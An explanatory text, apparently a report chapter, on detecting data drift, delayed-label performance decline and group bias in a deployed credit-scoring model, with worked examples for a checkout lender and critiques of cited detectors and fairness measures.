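Other detectors track the model's errors one case at a time. The drift detection method (DDM) keeps a running error rate p over n cases and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s exceeds the stored p by two stored standard errors, and an alarm at three. Suppose p + s was lowest for a payments firm's model after 10,000 payments, when the error rate was 2%. The stored standard error is then 0.14 percentage points, so DDM issues a warning when p + s reaches 2.28% and an alarm when it reaches 2.42%.

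ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a variable-length list of recent results. It checks whether it can split the list into an older and a newer part whose averages differ by more than chance would explain. If so, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. Otherwise the list keeps growing, which makes smaller changes detectable.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, compared ten drift detectors on 16 datasets and found that none was best on every measure. ADWIN ranked highest for the share of drifts it caught and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. DDM had fewer false alarms but was slower.

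The false alarm rate also depended heavily on the model being monitored. On one dataset with gradual drift, DDM went about 238,000 cases between false alarms when it monitored a simple probabilistic classifier, but only about 1,400 when it monitored a decision tree. A lender therefore can't rely on a detector's published false alarm rate if the lender uses a different kind of model.

All error-based detectors need outcome labels, so a change that begins at the checkout lender in September will not show in the error rate until December. Until then, the lender has to rely on indirect signs.

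### Repeated tests and false alarms

Monitoring software runs its tests repeatedly, so even a 5% false alarm rate produces many false alarms. If the lender tests 40 inputs every day, it can expect two false alarms a day, or 60 a month, when nothing has changed, and staff soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each of the 40 inputs then gets a limit of 0.125%, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. The correction also makes small real changes harder to detect. The detailed counts in Singh's experiment are identical with and without the correction, so they do not support Singh's claim that it greatly reduced false alarms.

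Ba uses the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The software ranks the 40 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.125%. It flags the input with that p-value and every input ranked before it. This suits a team that can tolerate one false alarm in twenty, but not one in two.

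Neither correction accounts for repeated testing over time if the lender applies it afresh each day. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per day, the chance of at least one in a month is almost 80%. The lender could spread the 5% over a month or a year of tests, but it has no planned final test, and it wants to be able to stop and investigate at any moment.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes anytime-valid sequential tests as methods whose measures of evidence remain valid whenever the analyst decides to stop. An analyst can build such a test as a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

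Suppose the lender normally refuses 12.5% of applicants and wants to know quickly if the rate has risen to 15%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each refusal, it multiplies the stake by 0.15/0.125 = 1.2, and after each approval by 0.85/0.875, or about 0.971. If the true rate is still 12.5%, the average multiplier is 0.125 × 1.2 + 0.875 × 0.971 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. The lender can check the stake after every application and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs.

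If the rate has risen to 15%, the stake reaches 20 after about 1,100 applications on average, which takes eight minutes at the lender's volume.

The guarantee covers only chance variation around a refusal rate of exactly 12.5%. Real refusal rates also vary between weekday mornings and Saturday nights, and this test would soon flag that variation as drift. The lender can allow for some of it by testing against "at most 13%" instead, with multipliers of 0.15/0.13 and 0.85/0.87. If the true rate is 15%, the alarm then takes about 13 minutes on average. For larger variation, the lender needs a separate expected rate for each time of the week.

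### No detector is best everywhere

In another comparison, Lukats and colleagues tested seven detectors that use only the input data. They tried 244 settings on eleven real data streams, including electricity, weather and insect sensor readings. They found no obvious best algorithm and concluded that operators will have to compare several.

Some settings made the detectors useless. The detector UDetect raised no alarms in 45% of its runs. Another detector, OCDD, raised alarms at regular intervals in 38% of its runs, which was no more useful than raising them on a fixed schedule.

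The researchers knew exactly when drift occurred, with stable periods in between, for only one real stream. It came from an insect trap in which experimenters had changed the temperature, and it contained five abrupt changes. D3, which trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds, scored best overall. It rarely raised false alarms, but its best configuration missed three of the five changes. The runner-up, BNDM, missed none but raised false alarms about four times as often. A hospital would probably prefer BNDM, while a team that has to investigate every alarm by hand might choose D3.

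For the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to judge detectors indirectly, by the accuracy of a classifier that began learning from scratch after each alarm. This favours detectors with frequent alarms, because restarting often tends to improve accuracy whether or not anything has changed. When they instead divided the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms, detectors with few alarms ranked higher. The ranking depended on the measure as well as the data.

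In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial drift into seven real datasets so that they would know when it began. Of the 14 methods they tested, SEED and STEPD, which both monitor a model's errors, performed most consistently. Gradual drift was harder to detect than abrupt drift. One method that used only input data ranked first when the researchers abruptly rearranged the input columns, but about 13th when they swapped the outcome labels of some cases and left the inputs unchanged.

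Cerqueira and colleagues gave the error-based detectors each outcome immediately after the prediction, so the ranking may not hold for a lender that waits 90 days for outcomes. The lender can still use their method by taking last year's applications, inserting the changes it is most worried about, such as a sudden influx of students or a slow rise in defaults, and counting how many changes each detector catches and how many false alarms it raises.

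### When a vendor changes its model

A system can also drift because a supplier has changed part of it. Suppose the lender uses a vendor's language model to sort applicants' job descriptions into occupations, which the credit model uses as an input. If the vendor updates the language model under the same name and without notice, "runs a food stall" may move from "self-employed" to "casual work" overnight. Some scores then change even though the applicants and the credit model have not.

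PSI on the occupation input might reveal this, but it could not show whether the language model or the applicants had changed. The lender can find out with a fixed test set. It stores 1,000 job descriptions with the categories they received at launch, sends the descriptions to the vendor every night and counts how many of the returned categories differ. Since the descriptions never change, any difference must come from the vendor's model or the software around it.

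Language models can give different answers to the same text even without an update, so the lender first has to measure how much the answers usually vary. If about 10 of the 1,000 answers usually differ between runs, 12 would be normal, but 40 would justify an alarm. The lender should also look at which answers changed, because 15 differences that all affect one occupation may matter more than 20 scattered ones.

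A fixed set covers only the cases it contains. A change that affects one description in 5,000 has less than a one in five chance of showing up among 1,000 random ones, but it would affect about 40 applicants a day. The lender can reduce this risk by adding rare and difficult cases to the set. It should also ask the vendor for a fixed version of the model and a contractual duty to announce updates. Even with both, the nightly test is useful for checking whether the vendor keeps its promise.

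### What to do after an alarm

A drift alarm shows that the data have changed, which doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong. The first check is whether the data are correct, because if a shop starts sending prices in cents instead of euros, its customers can appear to have changed dramatically. Correct data can also mislead. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats people with more than two recent credit enquiries as high-risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's file for a marketing campaign, each person gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's ability to repay has changed.

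If the problem is real, the lender has four main options.

In **recalibration**, the lender keeps the model but corrects its probabilities. This suits a prior shift, in which the ranking of applicants is still sound. If the odds of default rise as much as they did in the LendingClub data, a score of 6.3% corresponds to a real risk of 10%. The lender can multiply the odds in every score by 1.64 or, equivalently, lower its refusal threshold from 10% to 6.3%. Recalibration is quick and easy to reverse, but it doesn't fix a faulty ranking, and the lender has to guess the size of the correction until outcomes arrive.

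Retraining is the main remedy for concept drift because a new model can learn new relationships. It needs enough labelled cases from after the change, which the lender won't have for at least 90 days. Even then, the labels come only from applicants whom the old model approved. If the old model wrongly refused most market traders, the new one will have few examples of them repaying.

The lender can **roll back** to an earlier version of the model, the data software or the vendor's system. This works well if a recent update caused the problem, and it can take minutes if the old version is still available. It doesn't help if the applicants or the economy have changed, because the older model reflects present conditions even less.

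The lender can restrict the model to cases where it still seems reliable and handle the rest differently. For customers of the new student bookshops, it might cap loans at €200 or send applications to an analyst. The most extreme restriction is to stop using the model completely. Restrictions limit losses while the lender investigates, but they can fall mainly on one group of people, who then get less credit because the lender is uncertain about them.

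During the blind period, restriction is often the safest choice because the lender does not yet need to know how the relationship between data and default has changed. Small loans to the affected group also produce the outcome labels the lender will need to recalibrate or retrain the model.

### The risks of automatic retraining

Some organisations let an alarm start retraining without a person's decision. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for predicting heart disease. It retrains the model if the KS statistic over 30 days exceeds 0.20, and it blocks any model whose results for men and women differ by more than a set amount. The statistic never passed 0.20 in the 30-day simulation, so the trial provides no evidence about whether drift-triggered retraining would have improved or harmed the model.

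The trigger would work poorly for the checkout lender. In the four-band example the KS statistic is 0.10, so 10,000 extra refusals a day would not start retraining. Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged would not start it either.

Cerqueira and colleagues note that false alarms lead to unnecessary model updates and reduce trust in the system. Each update can introduce new errors, and if a broken data feed caused the alarm, the updated model learns from the bad data.

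Delayed labels can also bias a retrained model. If the software retrains on the last 30 days of loans, none of them has had 90 days in which to default. If it counts everyone who has not yet defaulted as a good payer, the new model will underestimate the risk of default for every kind of applicant.

Retraining also gives outsiders a way to influence the model. Solozobov distinguishes evasion, in which fraudsters imitate legitimate customers, from poisoning, in which they change what the model learns. At the lender, a fraud ring could open hundreds of similar accounts, take out small loans and repay them all. After the next retraining, the model would rate such accounts as safe, and the ring could then borrow the maximum on each and disappear. A person reviewing the training data might notice the near-identical customers, but an automatic process would need a check designed to find them.

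There is still a case for automation because manual retraining can take months in a large bank, during which a poor model keeps making decisions. A fraud model may also need updates faster than a committee can meet. But evidence on how well automated systems work in practice is limited. Nirujan and colleagues found that many of the studies they reviewed propose designs or prototypes, while fewer evaluate them in realistic production settings.

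A reasonable compromise is to automate the training but not the release. An alarm triggers training of a candidate model, software tests it on recent labelled cases, and a named person decides whether it replaces the old one. Before that decision, the lender can run the candidate in shadow mode, which Solozobov describes as standard practice at large payment processors. The candidate scores live applications, but only the old model's decisions take effect. Within a day, the lender knows how many decisions would change and for whom. Learning which model was right takes at least 90 more days, and is possible only for applicants the old model approved.

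## What can be known before outcomes arrive?

Before repayment figures come in, the lender can tell from applications whether its applicants have changed, but not whether people with the same data have become more likely to default. Several methods estimate a model's accuracy without outcomes, but they rely on assumptions that concept drift can break. To check those assumptions, the lender needs some outcomes sooner, or outcomes that its refusals would normally prevent.

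Waiting for outcomes is expensive if defaults rise. If the lender approves 87.5% of the 18 million applications it decides in 90 days, it grants 15.75 million loans. Suppose the default rate on these loans rises from 4% to 6% on the first day. The lender then grants 315,000 extra bad loans, worth €126 million at €400 each, before it sees any outcomes.

### Why applications alone cannot reveal concept drift

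A monitor without outcomes calculates a number T from the applications and raises an alarm if T passes a limit. T might be a PSI, an average score or the share of applications on which two models disagree. All of these are functions of X, because the models compute their scores from X. The proof that they miss concept drift takes three steps:

1. The probability of an alarm is the probability that T(X) passes the limit, which depends only on the distribution of X.
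2. If P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not, X has the same distribution before and after the change.
3. The probability of an alarm is therefore the same before and after the change.

A monitor that raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days will also raise an alarm on 5% of days after the drift, and neither more applications nor a better statistic would help. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument in general form. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a study of models that rank shares, proves that under such drift no monitor built only from predicted errors does better than chance.

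In the proof, X means only the data the lender collects, so collecting more data can make some hidden changes detectable. In an earlier example, shoppers took several loans at once from rivals that do not report to the credit bureau. If the lender collected bank account data, those loans would appear in the inputs, and a monitor could detect them. Many real changes also affect inputs and outcomes together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls this mixture drift and counts it as detectable without labels. But the alarm comes from the inputs, so it does not show how much default risk has changed.

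A fraudster can deliberately keep P(X) fixed. Suppose a ring submits 2,000 of the lender's 200,000 daily applications under stolen identities, and copies the mix of amounts, shops and credit files found among genuine customers, so that the applications as a whole look the same as before. The lender approves 87.5% of the fraudulent applications, the same rate as for the others, and loses €700,000 a day, or €63 million in 90 days. Such perfect imitation is difficult. If a ring reuses phones or delivery addresses, a lender that records them can find the pattern, but recording them means collecting more data about every honest customer.

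*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes detecting concept drift more directly by counting the cases in the region where a classifier is uncertain. This method gave significantly fewer false alarms than detectors that monitor the inputs alone. But the count is still computed from the inputs, and Solozobov points out that fraudsters can design their transactions to leave it unchanged.

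### Estimating accuracy from the model's own scores

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) uses a model's scores to estimate how often the model is right. The scores must be calibrated, so that, for example, 7% of applicants with a score of 7% default. If the lender approves such an applicant, its decision has a 93% chance of being right. If it refuses someone with a score of 20%, its decision has only a 20% chance of being right, because that is the chance that the person would have defaulted. The lender refuses anyway because a default costs it far more than it earns from a borrower who repays.

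The average of these probabilities is the expected accuracy. The table shows five applicants and a threshold of 10%. In the last column, concept drift has raised the default risk of the three approved applicants by ten percentage points each, but their data and scores are unchanged.

| Score | Decision | Chance of being right, if calibrated | True chance after concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Approve | 98% | 88% |
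| 4% | Approve | 96% | 86% |
| 7% | Approve | 93% | 83% |
| 20% | Refuse | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | Refuse | 60% | 60% |
| **Average** | | **73.4%** | **67.4%** |

*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes how CBPE, part of the open-source library NannyML, also estimates each type of error. For cases at or above the threshold, the scores add up to the expected number of correct flags, here 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Subtracting each score from one and adding the results gives the expected number of false positives, here 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Below the threshold, the same two sums give 0.13 expected missed defaults and 2.87 expected correct approvals. The estimated false positive rate is 1.2/(1.2 + 2.87), or about 29%. The lender could not observe this rate even after 90 days, because it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

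After the concept drift, CBPE still estimates accuracy at 73.4% because it uses only the scores, but the true accuracy is 67.4%. The expected number of defaults among the three approved applicants has risen from 0.13 to 0.43. Solozobov calls the method circular because it relies on calibration, which concept drift destroys, and says it then usually overestimates performance.

CBPE is more useful for covariate drift, but the scores must be right for each kind of applicant, not only on average. Suppose a score of 7% covers equal numbers of students with a 10% risk and older shoppers with a 4% risk. The score is calibrated until more students apply, then it is too low. Raw scores can also be wrong from the start. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that neural networks tend to be overconfident and argues that confidence-based estimates work poorly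 when one outcome is rare. The study used medical images and corrected the scores separately for each class. Defaults are rare too, so the lender should check its estimates separately for defaulters and good payers whenever it has labels.

### A test with injected drift

Solozobov tested a combination of label-free signals on 590,540 online card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The data covered 182 days, divided into a reference window and five later 30-day windows. A simple model trained on the reference window scored the transactions. A monitor combined the model's uncertainty, changes in its scores and in 52 inputs, and the age and completeness of the available labels. The result was a number between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence supported continuing to use the model.

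Solozobov injected drift in three scenarios. In one, random noise distorted three inputs. In another, the noise was smaller, but 3 to 30% of transactions also had wrong labels. In the last, the inputs stayed the same, but a growing share of frauds were labeled "legitimate", until the fraud rate fell to 0.2%. A drift counted as detected if the monitor's number fell more than 0.05 below its value for the same window without injected drift.

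| Injected change | Windows in which the monitor detected it | Monitor's number, last window | Same number calculated with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 0.294 | 0.167 |
| Inputs only | 5 of 5 | 0.105 | 0.121 |
| Inputs and labels | 5 of 5 | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| Labels only | 0 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

The monitor was certain to fail completely in the last row because its inputs were the same as in the first row. The result therefore illustrates the proof but adds no evidence for it. The relabelling also made fraud rarer overall, so the last row includes a prior shift as well as concept drift.

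The perfect detection rates show little about subtle drift, because the noise pushed the PSI of the inputs to at least 12.9, more than 50 times the alarm limit of 0.25. The test also compared the drifted data with an undrifted copy of the same month, which a real operator would not have. The monitor detected the mixed drift every time, but its estimate for the last window was better under mixed drift than under covariate drift (0.159 against 0.105), when the true value was much worse (0.037 against 0.121). An operator who used these estimates to decide which problem was more urgent would have chosen wrongly.

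### Detecting changes that harm the model

Many changes in a model's inputs do no harm, so some researchers look for signs that a change affects accuracy. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) propose a method called D3M, which uses disagreement between versions of a model. The model's last layer can generate many slightly different versions, all meant to fit the training data about equally well. These versions mostly agree on familiar cases but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, because the training data did not settle the answer.

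D3M draws repeated samples of familiar cases and, for each sample, records the largest share on which any version disagrees with the main model. It then calculates the same figure for new cases and raises an alarm if that figure exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values. At the checkout lender, this could distinguish an influx of students, about whom the versions disagree, from a harmless rise in applications at one well-known shop.

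The researchers tested D3M on three datasets where they knew performance had declined. With 50 new cases, it detected the decline in 69% of tests on heart disease records, 74% on everyday photographs and 99% on tissue images. With ten cases, the rates were 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases. An older method, Detectron, did better on two of the three datasets at 50 cases, but it needs the original training data and further training during monitoring, which can be impractical for sensitive records.

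Nguyen and colleagues used hospital data to test how D3M responds to harmless change. They trained a model on patients admitted before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. The model performed almost as well in later years, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to other age groups, performance fell, and both D3M and its competitors detected the change.

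D3M's mathematical guarantee assumes that the true relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so it doesn't cover concept drift. Disagreement can also cause false alarms. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) shows how Detectron can find a version of the model that disagrees with the main model on new cases even though the main model is still right about them.

In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe PRODEM, a system developed at Mastercard, where confirming fraud can take one to six months. PRODEM trains a second model to predict when the deployed fraud model will be wrong. They trained the fraud model on two months of data and the second model on the third month, then tested both on the following six months. They used two datasets, one with more than three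 million card transactions a month and the other with about five million active accounts.

On the transactions, 66% of the errors PRODEM predicted were real, and it found 64% of all errors. The best comparison method, which used the fraud model's uncertainty, scored 51% and 48%. On both datasets, PRODEM flagged declining performance in the fourth test month, while the other methods did so in the fifth or sixth. PRODEM also estimated that false positives on transactions had risen by 170%, when the actual rise was 201%. An early estimate is valuable because honest customers seldom have a way to report false positives as systematically as victims report fraud.

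The advantage of one or two months is less certain in live use, because the second model can't learn from the third month until that month's labels arrive, and several test months may have passed by then. PRODEM's formula, as written, for the share of fraud value detected also has true labels in its denominator, so an operator could not calculate it during the blind period. It is also unclear why the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised no alarm until the sixth month, since it normally detects tiny changes when run on millions of transactions. Sethi and colleagues do not explain this.

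The proof also applies to PRODEM, because its second model receives only inputs too. That model can detect conditions in which the fraud model failed before, but both models would miss a new kind of fraud with familiar inputs.

### Getting more from early outcomes

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses outcomes to separate concept drift from covariate drift. For each labelled case, its method calculates how unusual the outcome is, given the model's prediction, compared with earlier cases. It then bets an imaginary stake against the claim that nothing has changed, as in the refusal-rate test. A parallel test monitors only the inputs. If they change, the main test gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, so mild covariate drift should not cause an alarm. An alarm from the main test alone points to concept drift, while alarms from both tests point to covariate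 drift too extreme to correct for.

WATCH detected concept drift after an average of 116 cases on medical spending data, 190 on bicycle hire data and 173 on superconductor data. With the same limit on false alarms, the method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) needed 537, 603 and 803. The difference was smaller when Prinster and colleagues compared versions of both methods with looser limits, and it disappeared on the bicycle data.

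Both methods need the outcome of each case. The checkout lender approves about two loans a second, so even 803 labelled loans represent less than seven minutes of business. The lender must wait 90 days for outcomes, and WATCH would then detect drift about five minutes sooner. Knowing the type of drift is more useful to the lender than detecting it sooner, because concept drift calls for retraining and covariate drift may not.

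**Early arrears** let a lender estimate the default rate sooner. Suppose the first instalment is due after 30 days, and the lender counts missed payments five days later. In the past, 3% of borrowers missed the first instalment and 4% eventually defaulted. If 4.5% now miss it, the same ratio suggests that 6% will default. The lender gets this estimate after 7 million decisions instead of 18 million. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) applied a related idea to Microsoft's online sales, using incomplete fraud reports to infer current conditions. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* also uses partial outcomes to get around the limit it proves.

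The lender already has these payment records, so the method is cheap, but Solozobov warns that it fails if the pattern of early reports changes. A fault in the payment app could make thousands of good payers late, and a fraud ring could pay the first instalment to avoid attention. Treating each late payer as a likely defaulter also raises an ethical objection, because someone whose wages arrive two days after the due date may be able to repay. The lender can avoid this by using early arrears to check the model rather than to penalise individuals.

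**Challenger models** run permanently in shadow mode beside the deployed model. If the two normally disagree on 3% of applicants and the figure rises to 5%, someone should investigate. Solozobov rates such disagreement as a moderate indicator of concept drift, but did not test this. The proof shows that the rating is too high for two fixed models, because their rate of disagreement can change only if P(X) changes. A challenger can reveal a new relationship between inputs and outcomes only if it keeps learning from new outcomes, such as early arrears.

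Running a second model as a challenger takes money and staff time, and retraining it can take weeks or months. If both models learned from the same approved loans, they may make the same mistakes. If the challenger's results indicate that the lender is probably refusing many good payers, the lender has to decide whether to review those refusals or leave them in place until it has proof.

### Applicants whose outcomes never appear

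The lender can't learn whether the 25,000 applicants it refuses each day would have repaid, however long it waits. Its decisions determine which outcomes it can see, a problem known as selective labels. The Mastercard data has a similar gap. The bank declined about half of the card transactions, and Sethi and colleagues report a fraud rate, 0.42%, only for those it approved.

If software alone makes the decisions, the lender can learn about default among applicants like those it approves, but it has to guess about everyone above the threshold. If analysts also approve some borderline cases after reading the file, the approved cases may not be representative of everyone with the same score. Suppose 200 people have a score of 12%, the analysts approve the 100 who seem most reliable, and six of those default. The lender can't assume that six of the other 100 would have defaulted, because the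 analysts may have been right to consider them riskier. Missing outcomes can also distort comparisons of error rates between groups.

A cautious response to drift can widen the gap in outcome data. If a lender suspects that defaults have risen and lowers its refusal threshold from a 10% predicted risk of default to 6.3%, it stops lending to everyone between those two levels. Three months later, it has no new outcomes for the people it refused because of that suspicion.

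**Random approvals** show how often refused applicants would have defaulted. The lender approves a small, random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. At 1%, this means 250 loans a day. If 20% of them default, one day's loans give an estimate of the default rate to within about five percentage points, and 30 days' loans to within about 0.9 points. The selection must be random, because if an analyst chose the most promising cases, they would not represent the refused applicants as a whole. Random approvals do not shorten the blind period, because these borrowers also take 90 days to repay.

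The lender can vary the chance of approval to learn more from each loan. It might approve 5% of applicants who barely exceed the threshold and 0.1% of those with very high scores. To estimate the default rate among all refused applicants, it counts each loan from the first group as 20 and each loan from the second as 1,000.

If the lender randomly approves 250 loans a day of €400 each and 20% default, it loses up to €20,000 a day, or €7.3 million a year, before counting income from those who repay. That is much less than the €126 million of extra bad loans in the earlier example. But the comparison makes random approvals look somewhat better than they are, because they reveal errors among refused applicants and would not have prevented those losses.

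Borrowers can also suffer. Those who default may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record, and the lender expected one in five to default. Borrowers have not agreed to take part in an experiment, and lending to people who are unlikely to repay may break consumer protection rules. Two applicants with identical files also receive different answers by lottery, which is hard to explain to the one who is rejected.

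However, four in five of these applicants would repay. Without the experiment, the lender would refuse them all and never discover its mistake. The lender can reduce the harm by keeping loans small, charging no late fees and not reporting defaults to the credit bureau. But people may repay a €50 loan without penalties differently from a €400 loan with them, so each protection makes the result a less reliable guide to ordinary lending.

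The lender should exclude suspected fraud from its random approvals. If it approved 1% of all refused applications at random, a fraud ring could submit 10,000 hopeless applications and expect 100 loans, and the people whose identities it stole might receive the bills. The lender could instead ask a sample of the applicants it refused for suspected fraud to prove their identity. It would then find some of the honest people its fraud checks had stopped, without lending any money first.

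## How is bias detected in a running model?

Repayment records, including those from random approvals, also help a lender find out whether its model treats groups differently. The lender calculates the same figure for each group, such as the share of applicants it approves or the share of good payers it refuses, and checks whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. It needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and many firms don't have that information.

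### Ways to compare groups

The simplest measure is the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the highest approval rate of any group. If a lender approves 56% of women and 72% of men, the ratio is 56/72, or 0.78. Under the four-fifths rule from US employment discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of hiring tools in New York, calls the rule a convention and points out that a ratio above or below 0.8 does not settle whether an employer has discriminated.

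The ratio depends on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals, and a firm that approves nearly everyone will almost always pass if it counts approvals. After the factory closure in the earlier example, the lender refused 17.5% of one group and 12.5% of the other. The approval rates were 82.5% and 87.5%, a ratio of 0.94, which passes easily even though one group's refusal rate was 40% higher.

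Some firms limit the gap in percentage points instead. The heart disease system that Hossain and colleagues built blocks any new model that flags men and women at rates more than five points apart. This kind of limit has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a large relative difference when both rates are low. If an employer shortlists 6% of men and 2% of women, the gap is only four points, but women are a third as likely as men to be shortlisted.

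Another approach is to compare the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of defaulters whom the model misses) across groups. A model satisfies "equalised odds" if both rates are the same in every group.

Auditors need to agree beforehand which outcome counts as positive, because a policy that mixes up the definitions would limit the wrong error. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes a cap on the gap in false negative rates for a loan approval system. A false negative is a good payer who gets no loan if "positive" means creditworthy, but a defaulter who gets one if it means a predicted default, as it does for the checkout lender.

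A model is calibrated by group if its scores match actual default rates among women and men separately. If the model only flags or clears applicants, the nearest equivalent is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged applicants who default.

### Why the measures conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova examined the conflict between these measures in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica had accused one such program of bias because it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The program's defenders replied that its predictions were about equally reliable for both. Both claims can be true, because the measures are linked by an identity:

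FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the lender, p is a group's default rate, and FPR and FNR are the model's false positive and false negative rates for that group. The identity follows from counting applicants. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and the model has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate (p) | 10% | 20% |
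| Defaulters | 100 | 200 |
| Defaulters the model flags | 60 | 120 |
| Good payers the model flags | 40 | 80 |
| All good payers | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 4.4% | 10% |

If p is the share of a group that defaults and FNR is the share of defaulters the model misses, then flagged defaulters make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. PPV is the share of flagged people who default, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged good payers for each flagged defaulter, which here means two for every three. Multiplying these two quantities gives flagged good payers as a share of the group, and dividing the result by the share of good payers, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

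A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model misses the same share of defaulters in each, yet good payers in group B are more than twice as likely to be flagged. The lender could reduce group B's false positive rate to 4.4% by flagging fewer people, but if the PPV stayed at 0.6, the model would miss 73% of group B's defaulters instead of 40%. To keep catching 60% of them, the lender would need a better model for group B, with a PPV of 0.77. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if both groups have the same default rate or the model flags no good payers.

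The same arithmetic can expose doubtful results. Hossain and colleagues report that their original model had identical error rates for men and women but flagged one sex 31 points more often. That is possible only if heart disease was at least 31 points more common in that sex. After reweighting the training data, they report an accuracy of 86%, with the flag rates for men and women within about four points of each other and the error rates within three. These figures can all be right for the same patients only if a small minority or a large majority had heart disease. Close to half did in this dataset, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

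### What choosing a measure means for the lender

| What the lender makes equal | What it accepts if default rates differ | When it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates | Stricter risk limits for one group than for another | The same day |
| False positive and false negative rates | Flags that are more reliable in one group than in another | After 90 days, with random approvals |
| Calibration or PPV | More wrong refusals, or more missed defaulters, in one group | After 90 days, with random approvals |

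To refuse 15% of both groups in the example, the lender would have to refuse 50 more people in group A and 50 fewer in group B. It would then refuse some people in A who are safer than some it approves in B. It would probably also need a separate threshold for each group, and in many countries that could itself be unlawful discrimination.

A lender that doubts its outcome labels still has an argument for equal refusal rates. Customers who withhold instalments over a missing delivery count as defaulters, so if the shops that serve group B deliver late more often, part of the difference in default rates comes from the shops. A model calibrated to those labels would overstate the risk of every later applicant from group B.

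Equal false positive rates protect reliable people from being treated as risky because others in their group defaulted. The case for calibration is that a loan someone can't repay harms them, so a lender doesn't help borrowers by ignoring real differences in risk. A lender can't use statistics to decide which aim matters more. It should choose before launch and state its reasons, because a firm that chooses after seeing the results can nearly always find a measure on which it does well. It should also keep calculating the other measures, so that it knows who is worse off under its choice and by how much.

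### Bias that develops after launch

A model that passes a bias check at launch can fail one later, as the surgery models did when the gap in their accuracy between women and men widened over ten years. The lender therefore has to track the gap between groups over time as well as each group's rate.

When a gap in approval rates widens, the lender needs to know whether its applicants have changed or the model now treats similar people differently. Suppose the model approves 70% of students and 90% of everyone else, regardless of sex. If 10% of women and 10% of men are students, it approves 88% of each group. The lender then signs up a chain of bookshops near nursing colleges, and the share of students among women rises to 40%. The approval rate for women falls to 82%, although the model still treats female and male students alike. The gap may still be unlawful, since a rule that looks neutral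 can discriminate, but its cause suggests that the lender should examine how the model scores students.

A model can also widen a gap through its own decisions. Basir describes a loop in which a system's outputs influence people's behaviour, which changes the data the system later receives. At the lender, a refused applicant may apply to three other firms, and the extra enquiries on their credit file worsen their next score. If the lender refuses one group more often from the start, that group's scores will deteriorate faster, even if its members repay as reliably as before. Retraining can strengthen the loop, because the refusals also leave the lender with fewer repayment records from that group.

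To test for such a loop, the lender can follow people whose scores were just above or below its 10% threshold. Applicants at 9.9% and 10.1% are almost alike, but only those at 9.9% got a loan. If the refused applicants have much worse scores six months later, the refusals probably caused part of the difference. The lender can repeat the comparison within each group to see whether refusals harm one group more. Basir proposes similar continuous audits, with a rollback if gaps exceed a limit, but reports no trial results.

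### Small groups

Chance variation makes small groups hard to monitor. Suppose a model flags 10% of good payers overall, and each week an analyst checks the rate for one small group using a sample of 400 known good payers. If the group's true rate is also 10%, the weekly figure has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 percentage points, so it will usually lie between about 7% and 13%. If the true rate is 12%, the weekly figure will rise above that range only a little more than one week in four.

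The analyst needs about 1,850 good payers, or nearly five weeks of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The betting test described earlier for refusal rates would need about 1,400 on average.

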